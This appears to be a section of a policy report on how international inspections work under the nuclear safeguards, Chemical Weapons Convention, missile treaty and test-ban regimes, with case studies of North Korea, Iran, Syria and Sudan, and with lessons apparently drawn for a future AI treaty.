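Inspectors took wipe samples and examined waste at the declared plant in Yongbyon. Plutonium from used fuel contains some plutonium-241, which slowly decays into the element americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so inspectors can calculate the date of separation from the proportion of americium. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also differed in composition from the plutonium North Korea had presented. North Korea had evidently separated plutonium more often than it admitted,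 but inspectors could not determine from the samples how much it had made.

American satellite images showed two sites near the plant that appeared to hold waste from earlier separations and that North Korea had tried to disguise. North Korea called them military sites and refused to let inspectors take samples. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection, and the board supported him after seeing the images.

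On March 12, 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The board referred the case to the Security Council, which in May called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history.

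The Agreed Framework of October 1994 ended the immediate crisis. North Korea froze its plutonium production under IAEA monitoring in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. It did not have to settle the questions about its past production until construction of the first reactor was well advanced. The arrangement collapsed in late 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors never took samples at the two waste sites. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea among the agency's tasks.

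The inspectors found a serious discrepancy within months of their first visit, but the agency could not force its way into the waste sites, and the Security Council was unwilling to do much about the refusal. Still, the request for access turned a technical dispute over samples into an open refusal that governments had to deal with, and the freeze that followed halted plutonium production for eight years.

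### What the Additional Protocol added

After its experiences in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA sought wider powers that it could use without openly accusing a state. In 1997 its board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The protocol requires the state to declare much more, including uranium mines, research that involves no nuclear material, factories that make parts for enrichment equipment, and every building on a nuclear site.

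It also gives inspectors complementary access, meaning short-notice visits to places beyond the usual inspection points. At a nuclear site, they can use it to confirm that nothing undeclared is there. Elsewhere, they generally need a question or an inconsistency to resolve. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, inspectors can enter within 24 hours, and in some cases within two. The host may ask for managed access, which lets it cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes to protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

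Inspectors used complementary access 183 times in 2018, in about 6% of their field visits. The IAEA has invoked special inspections only twice. Romania invited one of them in 1992, after its new government decided to disclose plutonium work done under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu.

Special inspections have stayed rare partly because complementary access often serves the same purpose. Baker notes that investigating a suspect site is politically much easier under an Additional Protocol. A formal request for a special inspection signals that the agency distrusts the state's explanations, and after North Korea every director general knew that a refusal could lead to a crisis. Sanchez and Urpelainen's point about monitors who fear destroying the treaty they serve may also apply here.

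In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in 2008, and then refused further access. Several governments and outside experts urged the agency to demand a special inspection, but it never did. In 2011 its board reported Syria to the Security Council on the evidence it already had.

States can decline the Additional Protocol. By mid-2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had the protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

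The protocol also affects what the agency can conclude. With enough information, it can conclude that all nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful use. Otherwise, it can draw that conclusion only about the declared material. According to an EU statement to the board, in 2025 the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states with comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol, while its evaluation of 63 others was still open. An open evaluation does not mean that the agency suspects a violation, since establishing that a country has no hidden program takes far more evidence than checking its nuclear material accounts.

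### Where the agency spends its effort

The IAEA tailors its safeguards to each state. Its analysts map the state's possible routes to a weapon, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. They estimate how long each route would take, using a standard model of an undeclared plant that experts from member states helped define. Routes of two years or less count as near term, and those of five years or more as long term. Shorter routes and more sensitive materials call for more frequent and intensive checks.

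To detect the secret steps on a route, inspectors use complementary access, and analysts in Vienna study satellite images, trade data and other information. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states. It reports that the number of expected visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. The agency had to make the change within its existing resources.

Those resources are modest. The latest inspection figures are for 2025 and come from the agency's annual safeguards statement, as summarized by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. An IAEA overview for 2023 gives more detail on equipment and samples, and *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) covers funding.

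| Measure | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| States where the IAEA applied safeguards | 190 | 2025 |
| Nuclear facilities and other locations visited | more than 1,400 | 2025 |
| Inspections and other field visits | nearly 3,000 | 2025 |
| Days in the field | 14,302 | 2023 |
| Seals checked | 26,000 | 2023 |
| Surveillance cameras in use | 1,376 | 2023 |
| Environmental samples | 600 | 2023 |
| Commercial satellite images acquired | 1,768 | 2023 |
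| Regular budget for nuclear verification | €171.4 million | 2026 |
| Total regular budget | €442.1 million | 2026 |

The verification budget comes to roughly €120,000 per location a year, including laboratories and office staff. This fits Coe and Vaynman's view that inspections cost little compared with an arms race. But governments still economize on inspections. They froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 level, although the amount of material under safeguards keeps growing. The number of field visits has hardly changed since 2018, when it was 3,011. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU put unpaid contributions to the regular budget at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for that year.

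Even this system has gaps in its rules. The IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about 11 of the 190 states, because an old exemption for countries with little nuclear material suspends most of its rights there.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran applied the Additional Protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021, according to a timeline by ABC 17 News. While the protocol applied, inspectors used complementary access to visit three undeclared sites and found man-made uranium particles at all of them. Iran never explained the particles to the IAEA's satisfaction. Routine inspections of declared plants continued after Iran stopped applying the protocol, so the IAEA still knew fairly well how much enriched uranium Iran was producing.

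In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% at the time, containing up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, and enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach that level.

Iran has not told the agency how much of this material survived or where it is. Under the timeliness goal, inspectors should have checked it within a month, but almost a year and a half later they still have not seen it. A JNS report from February 2026 says inspectors had made at least one visit to every nuclear facility spared by the bombing, except a power plant under construction. Iran gave no access to the damaged facilities and told the agency that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially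 impracticable".

A second war began on February 28, 2026. An interim accord between Washington and Tehran in June raised hopes that inspectors would return, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the accord required inspections. Two days before he spoke, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that Iran had no plans to allow them. Grossi said that inspectors would start by checking whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

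In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. That month inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, which uses low-enriched Russian fuel, but no other facility. The agency said in its November 13 report that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that the agency is also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran disclosed just before the 2025 war and which no inspector has ever entered.

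Iran says that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens it with attack. The argument is self-serving, but it also clearly illustrates the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. An accurate declaration of where the surviving uranium is would help both inspectors and anyone planning the next air strike.

A special inspection would add little here, because the agency already has the right to see declared uranium under the ordinary rules and Iran is refusing access. The longer inspectors go without access, the less they will be able to establish later. If they eventually find 300 kg of the 440.9 kg, they may be unable to tell whether the rest is under rubble or in a hidden store.

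### Why routine and special inspections depend on each other

In North Korea, the grounds for a special inspection came from routine safeguards work. Inspectors had access to the declared plant, so they could take samples, and the samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. The agency then used satellite images to decide where to look next. In Iraq, inspectors had access to the declared reactors, but the agency was not looking for anything beyond them.

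Routine accounting also makes a secret program larger and easier to spot. If a state cannot take uranium from its declared stock without risking detection, a hidden enrichment plant needs a hidden supply of uranium, and perhaps a hidden plant to process it. Each extra step gives intelligence agencies and inspectors another chance to notice the program, but this only helps if someone can investigate their suspicions on site.

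For that purpose, complementary access, a modest power that inspectors use often, has proved more practical than the drastic and rarely invoked special inspection. It lets the agency ask about an unusual building without accusing the government of cheating. The agency can still request a special inspection if a state will not answer, but the effect of that request depends on how other governments respond if the state refuses.

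Baker finds no known major failure in countries with both comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol, a better record than the older system's. This comparison probably makes the protocol look more effective than it is, because at most a few states are known to have attempted a serious violation while it applied to them, and states that plan to cheat have good reason not to join. North Korea never had an Additional Protocol in force, Syria had none when it was building its suspected reactor, and Iran stopped applying its own more than four years before inspectors lost track of its uranium.

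## Chemical weapons: industry inspections and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 members; only Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. A director-general heads its staff, known as the Technical Secretariat. An Executive Council of 41 member states oversees the work.

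Unlike the NPT, the convention lets no member keep its weapons. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), members have destroyed all 72,304 tons they declared, and the United States finished last, in July 2023. The OPCW now has to make sure nobody builds new weapons, which means monitoring the civilian chemical industry.

A factory that makes pesticides or ink may use some of the same ingredients and equipment as one that makes nerve agent or mustard gas. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts if someone intends to harm people with it, even chlorine, which is legal for treating water. Inspectors can't observe intentions, so routine monitoring relies on lists of chemicals and on quantities.

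### Which plants states must declare

The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served mainly as weapons and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals can help make weapons but also have some legitimate uses, and industry does not produce them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals can also help make weapons, but industry produces them in bulk. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals and might be able to switch to making weapons.

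A state must declare any plant whose yearly output exceeds a threshold. In most categories, plants above a second, higher threshold are also subject to routine inspection.

| Category | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g | 100 g |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 ton | 10 tons |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tons | 200 tons |
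| Other organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tons, or 30 tons if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tons |

A few especially toxic Schedule 2 chemicals have much lower thresholds, and the rules for all Schedule 2 chemicals also cover plants that process or consume them.

The convention binds states, so each government needs a law that makes firms report to it. In Britain, firms send their figures to the government, which passes them to The Hague within 90 days of the end of the year. The government also sends forecasts for Schedule 2 and 3 plants at least 60 days before the new year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

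### Which plants inspectors visit

Inspectors check that a declared plant's activities match its declaration and that it is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative. Inspectors return to Schedule 2 plants at intervals that depend on the risk. They give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to four days. Schedule 3 plants and those in the fourth category are too numerous to inspect this way, so the secretariat picks them at random, giving some weight to geography and to what it knows about each site. Their operators get five days' notice of a visit that normally lasts one day.

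The convention also limits these random visits to 3 + 0.05N a year for a state with N declared plants in the two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A state with 100 such plants can receive up to eight visits a year. A state with 1,000 reaches the limit of 20, so inspectors would need 50 years to visit each plant once.

By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. It planned 200 for 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. The American Chemical Society reported that states had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites by mid-2014. If the number is still similar, 200 visits would reach about 4% of the sites in a year, whereas the IAEA makes about two visits a year for each nuclear location. In November 2026 the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, asked all divisions to pause operational activities from December 1 because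 members had not paid about a quarter of the year's budget (TASS, *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026).

Routine inspections therefore make it somewhat risky to produce weapons at a declared plant, but they do not cover undeclared plants. The negotiators created challenge inspections for those.

### How a challenge inspection works

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarizes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through the challenge inspection procedure using a fictional country.

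- Request: Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or undeclared. It must state a concern about compliance, but it needs no particular standard of evidence and does not have to reveal its sources. The secretariat cannot start a challenge inspection itself.
- Vote: The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the convention. This takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41. The accuser and the accused cannot vote, and an absent member in effect supports the inspection.
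- Notice: The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
- Access: The inspectors must reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. The host has up to 108 hours from their arrival to let them inside.
- Duration: The inspection can last 84 hours, counted around the clock, unless the host agrees to more.
- Report: The inspectors write a preliminary report within 72 hours and a draft final report within 20 days. The host can comment but cannot insist on changes.

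On paper this is a very strong right, since the host must admit the inspectors and the Council can hardly block them. But the notice period and the 108 hours add up to five days in which a violator can clean up. Inspectors may search trucks that leave the site, but not personal cars. During one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles drove out at a shift change, and the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and trucks carrying drums. A violator could easily remove papers and small items this way, but not a production line.

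### Managed access in practice

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host must give inspectors access to establish the facts about the alleged violation, but it may protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to the allegation. The inspectors and the host negotiate how to do both. At a pilot plant with a secret production process, for example, one inspector may walk through and check for weapons while the rest of the team waits at the door.

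Another technique is to choose rooms at random. In the workshop's scenario, the inspectors could enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If a single room held the evidence, they would miss it two times in three. Several participants thought the method suited rows of identical storage bunkers better than laboratories. They preferred that the inspectors first walk through the whole building with the doors open, then choose five rooms to search.

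Chemical analysis can also expose trade secrets, so the inspectors' equipment runs software that hides part of the result. At the strictest setting, the software shows only whether a sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical. The chemist then cannot tell whether the match is exact or whether the machine is working properly. The software also does not report chemicals outside the schedules, so a violator might choose one of those. Tucker suggests that inspectors instead run the full analysis in front of the host.

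British officials concluded from their own trials that inspectors could be given some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if the host prepared it carefully. Hiding too much can backfire. In one British exercise, the hosts confined the accusing state's observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference to complain of a cover-up. The participants in these exercises were cooperative, but a government with a real weapons program could use a host's rights to stall.

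### Why no state has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, according to the OPCW. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) explains that the secretariat still trains for one and reports to the Council on its readiness.

The accusations against Sudan seem well suited to the procedure. In 2025 the United States said it had concluded that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons in the country's civil war in 2024, and it imposed sanctions. In July 2026 it told the Executive Council that inspectors needed immediate and unrestricted access (The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026)). A challenge request would have legally obliged Sudan to admit them. Instead, several states took the milder step of formally asking Sudan for clarification,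 according to the OPCW (The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026)). Sudan denies the accusations. In late November Dallafior said she still lacked sufficiently detailed information and had offered technical help with Sudan's own investigation (The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026)).

One explanation for this restraint is fear of retaliation. When Tucker's workshop met, the United States was accusing Iran of violations, and Cuba was accusing the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. A government that demands an inspection of another country's military site may soon face a demand to inspect one of its own, and it would need 31 votes to block that inspection.

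The accuser may also be wrong, or be right but unable to prove it. According to Tucker's report, inspectors are unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled munitions. If they find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent. By then the accuser may have exposed its intelligence sources, because inspectors need precise information and anything the Council discusses is likely to leak. In Sudan, the alleged attacks date from 2024 and 2025, and chlorine disperses quickly in the heat. A workshop where soldiers filled gas cylinders would be a better target than the attack sites, if the accuser knows where it is.

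Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that challenge inspections go unused when a great power protects the violator. The voting rule weakens this explanation somewhat, because an ally cannot stop the inspection on its own, but it can still punish the accuser or prevent any consequences afterwards. The explanation fits Syria, which had Russia's support, and Russia itself. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the convention, but it asked the OPCW to identify who had used chemicals in Ukraine and did not demand an inspection on Russian soil. The explanation works less well for Sudan, whose army has no protector as committed as Russia was to the Syrian government. The United States had also already incurred most of the diplomatic damage of an accusation by imposing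 sanctions.

According to Tucker, many governments would take a request for a challenge inspection as an insult if it came without prior consultation. The convention encourages members to resolve doubts privately first, although this also warns a violator, who can then remove the evidence. Consultation can explain a delay of some months, but it hardly explains why no member has requested a challenge inspection in 29 years.

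Deterrence is harder to assess because decisions to give up a weapons program leave no public record. Some governments may have made that decision because inspectors could demand to see any building. But successful deterrence would leave few suspicions, so it cannot explain why governments that openly accuse others do not request an inspection.

A challenge inspection also runs into Dai's collective-action problem, since the government that requests it risks retaliation and embarrassment while all 193 members share the benefit. That government can often get what it wants with less risk by other means. The United States, for example, imposed sanctions without an inspector's report. Disuse also makes a challenge politically harder to request. The experts at Tucker's workshop wanted one or two a year so that nobody would see them as a major event, but there have been none in nearly three decades,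 so the first would be a major diplomatic event.

### Syria: what the declaration left out

A chemical attack is easier to notice than a hidden stockpile, because victims show symptoms and the chemicals leave traces in soil and blood. The OPCW has separate procedures for investigating attacks. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), a team can deploy in under 24 hours. Member states can request an investigation, and the director-general can start one in response to serious allegations. In 2014 the director-general used this power to set up a fact-finding mission for Syria.

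Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals and 26 locations. The OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that all the declared weapons had been destroyed, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. Its experts checked the declaration against samples, documents and interviews, and built up a list of 26 unresolved issues.

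The attacks were also evidence that Syria still had chemical weapons. In late March 2017, more than a year after the last declared chemicals had been destroyed, sarin and chlorine were used in attacks on the town of Ltamenah. In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that government forces had used the sarin, which would mean that Syria had kept some of its stock or made more. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The members suspended Syria's voting rights the following year.

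In Dai's terms, the effect of these attacks was apparent, but their source was disputed, and the main suspect was the victims' own government. Much of the early evidence reached the outside world through rescue workers, doctors and campaign groups. Investigators could establish who had carried out particular attacks, but not find the rest of the weapons program while the government running it kept it hidden.

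That changed after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW (2026) reported that from March 2025 inspectors visited 20 locations, took 19 samples and interviewed experts from the old program. In January 2026 the new government handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents. In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 sites beyond the 26 that Assad's government declared (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026).

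In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). It regained its voting rights in July, and in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs. But 19 of the 26 issues remained open in September, and the OPCW did not yet consider the declaration complete (Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*). In early November a team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, Dallafior told the members' annual conference. Land mines, damaged buildings and destroyed records slow the work. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that the United States has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

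Syria is an imperfect test of the challenge inspection, because members had another way to get inspectors in. A special Council decision of September 2013 let them name further suspect sites for the secretariat to inspect. Still, after a chemical attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed suspected weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target.

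### When inspections depend on an accusation

The host can stall the convention's milder procedures, as Sudan has done with requests for details, although they are easy to start. A challenge inspection is hard to refuse, but it requires a government to make an accusation. None has been willing to do so, even when it was confident enough to impose sanctions or drop bombs. If a treaty relies on challenge inspections for undeclared sites, those sites may in practice never be inspected.

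Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that technical warning signs trigger inspections under an AI treaty, so that no state has to accuse another. The treaty organization could also decide when to inspect, though for the IAEA, complementary access has proved more useful than special inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no equivalent of complementary access. The OPCW can routinely inspect declared plants, but it cannot decide on its own to inspect an undeclared building, because a state must first formally request a challenge inspection.

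## Missile treaties and the nuclear test ban: rivals watching each other

The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's nuclear missiles themselves rather than putting an international organization in charge. At first they watched only from outside, and from 1988 they also sent inspectors. For nuclear tests, governments chose a worldwide network of sensors that detects explosions, backed by inspectors who can investigate suspicious signals. The network is already running, but inspectors will have no right to visit sites until the test ban treaty takes effect.

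### Satellites and the promise to leave them alone

The first Soviet-American agreements on missiles, signed in 1972, did not provide for inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defenses, and an interim agreement known as SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side checked on the other with its own monitoring equipment, known as national technical means. Satellites photographed missile silos, which cannot move, and submarines in shipyards. Radars tracked test flights, and receivers picked up telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back to its engineers.

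The treaties also protected this spying. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide weapons from them, so neither could blind a satellite or put a roof over a new silo to conceal it. START, signed in 1991, also banned nearly all encryption of telemetry. Under New START, which followed in 2010, states could still use their usual concealment practices at intercontinental missile bases and build shelters against the weather.

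The promise not to interfere needs little separate monitoring, because a state that loses a satellite notices at once, usually has one obvious suspect, and can retaliate in kind.

Satellite images could not show what was inside a missile, however. SALT I limited launchers because they were visible, but both sides were fitting single missiles with several warheads. START assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that counting launchers then gave an upper limit on deployed warheads, but not necessarily the actual number. Finding the actual number required on-site inspections.

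### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. A complete ban is easier to monitor than a limit, because finding a single missile of the banned type proves a violation. The Soviet SS-20 was still hard to monitor, because it traveled on trucks and its first stage closely resembled that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at a plant in Votkinsk, and satellites could not show which missile was inside a closed container.

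The two sides therefore agreed to permanent monitoring at one factory each. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk plant for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah, which had made rocket motors for one of the banned American missiles. The Americans at Votkinsk measured large containers and could X-ray the missiles inside, but they had no right to enter the assembly halls. The work was tedious, and its narrow scope helped make it acceptable because the inspectors learned little beyond what was leaving by that gate. Only national intelligence could have found a second, secret factory.

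Baker points out that the two countries accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before extending them to the more important long-range ones under START. He finds no known major failure in the monitoring of the INF Treaty, START or New START, and says the monitoring caught the few known attempts at serious violations, including work on a banned type of missile. Any violations that nobody discovered would be missing from this record.

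The INF Treaty collapsed even though the United States detected a violation. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, as it specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected without inspectors. Russia denied it, years of protests changed nothing, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### What New START inspectors could count

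New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Monitoring began with self-reporting. The two governments regularly exchanged data on the number, location and technical characteristics of their weapons, and notified each other of changes in between. For example, if an American heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours, the United States told Russia. The two governments exchanged 1,800 notifications in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

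Inspectors then checked samples of the data. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, which the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides into two types.

- Ten Type One inspections went to bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile and the nuclear weapons on a bomber.
- Eight Type Two inspections went to sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair facilities. Inspectors could count launchers and confirm that the other side had really converted or destroyed the weapons it had reported as gone.

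At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile at short notice and checked its number of warheads against the host's list. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Because the inspectors needed only a count, the treaty settled most questions of access in advance, whereas managed access at a chemical plant involves long negotiations over rooms and samples.

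New START dropped permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. Russia instead had to announce when a new missile was about to leave the plant, which gave American satellites a chance to follow it.

### How New START ended

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, arguing that Russia could not admit Americans to its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped exchanging data, though both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits. For the treaty's last three years, each side again had to monitor the other from outside.

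New START expired on February 5, 2026. Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year, but President Donald Trump did not accept and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, explained the decision in Geneva. In his speech, reprinted in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he granted that data exchanges and inspections had provided some verification. His main complaint was about the treaty's coverage, which better monitoring would not have fixed. The treaty left out Russia's thousands of shorter-range nuclear weapons, its new nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile, and the whole Chinese arsenal.

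Nothing has replaced New START. After a press report that negotiators had discussed informally observing its limits for six months, the Kremlin said any extension would have to be formal. An American official said in February that he knew of no such agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. At the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman was still saying that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026: *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Both countries still have their satellites, but their promise under New START not to interfere with each other's satellites lapsed along with the treaty's limits.

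### Three inspections or seven

Governments argued about inspections for nuclear tests long before they accepted any for missiles. In early 1963, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, while the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language.

The inspections were meant for underground tests, which shake the earth much as earthquakes do. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction and produces mainly compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their path. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists can compare the two kinds of wave when an event is large and many stations record it. But a distant station may receive only a faint trace of the first wave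 from a small event, and the United States had no stations inside the Soviet Union. Every year, a number of small events occurred there that nobody could classify with confidence.

Suppose there were 70 such events in a year and one of them was a secret test. If inspectors chose at random, seven inspections would find the test 10% of the time and three inspections 4% of the time. Inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious events first, and a government that tested repeatedly would risk detection each time. But neither number of inspections came close to guaranteeing detection, and seismologists could not show that seven was enough and three was too few.

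According to War on the Rocks, each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government should accept. Moscow regarded every inspection as an opportunity for espionage. Washington had asked for 20 inspections in 1960 and had since lowered its demand, but any treaty also needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty that the two countries signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

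### A network that listens for explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It was designed to be monitored mainly by a network of sensors, which the CTBTO, the treaty's organization in Vienna, supervises. When complete, the network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how much of it was working at the end of 2025.

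| Type of station | Certified | Planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 155 | 170 | Waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 54 | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases |

The first three types can locate an explosion, but a large chemical explosion produces similar waves. Radioactive particles or gases can show that an explosion was nuclear. Rock may trap the particles from an underground test, so the plans include 40 systems that detect noble gases such as xenon, which escape more easily. Only 26 of these systems had been certified.

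The stations send their data to Vienna. The standard software, as described in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026), compares the average strength of the vibrations over a short interval with the average over a longer one, and registers a signal when the ratio passes a set level. Other software then works out whether signals at several stations came from the same event, and analysts review the results. Setting the level too low would fill the list with false signals from passing trucks and ocean waves, but setting it too high would miss small explosions.

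The CTBTO says the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. It detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The limit varies by place, and at a known test site analysts can detect smaller explosions by searching new data for the pattern of an earlier one. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites an estimate that this method could lower the limit to a few tons at such sites. Kitov thinks the official bulletin for the region around Lop Nur, China's test site, is complete only above about magnitude 4, and that the same method would recover many of the missing events.

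A state can also muffle a test by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that much less of the energy passes into the rock. The best result on record, in a salt dome, made an explosion look 70 times smaller. For hard rock, American scientists expect a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton test would resemble one of 8 to 15 tons. But hiding a 1,000-ton explosion takes a cavity about 20 meters in radius, and Kitov warns that vaporized material may leak through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test.

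### The vote for an on-site inspection

When sensor data leave it unclear what happened, the treaty lets any party request an inspection and sets out the procedure (CTBTO, 2023).

- The request must rest on data from the network, on national technical means, or on both.
- The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself.
- The Executive Council, which has 51 members, decides within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 members must vote in favor.
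- The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and continue unless a majority of the Council stops them.
- An inspection can last 60 days, and a majority can extend it by up to 70 more. Drilling also needs a majority.

This reverses the rule in the chemical weapons treaty, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote against it. Under the test ban, a member's absence has the same effect as a vote against the inspection. Seats are divided by region, and even if all 17 members from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe voted in favor, they would need 13 more votes. The threshold was a compromise between governments that wanted inspections to proceed almost automatically and others, including China, that wanted them to be harder to approve.

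Some of the evidence does not last. Inspectors would listen around the explosion site for small aftershocks, which die away, and sample the soil for radioactive gases. About half of any xenon-133 decays every five days, leaving less than a thousandth after two months. The search area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometers, so it matters that the monitoring network estimates the location well.

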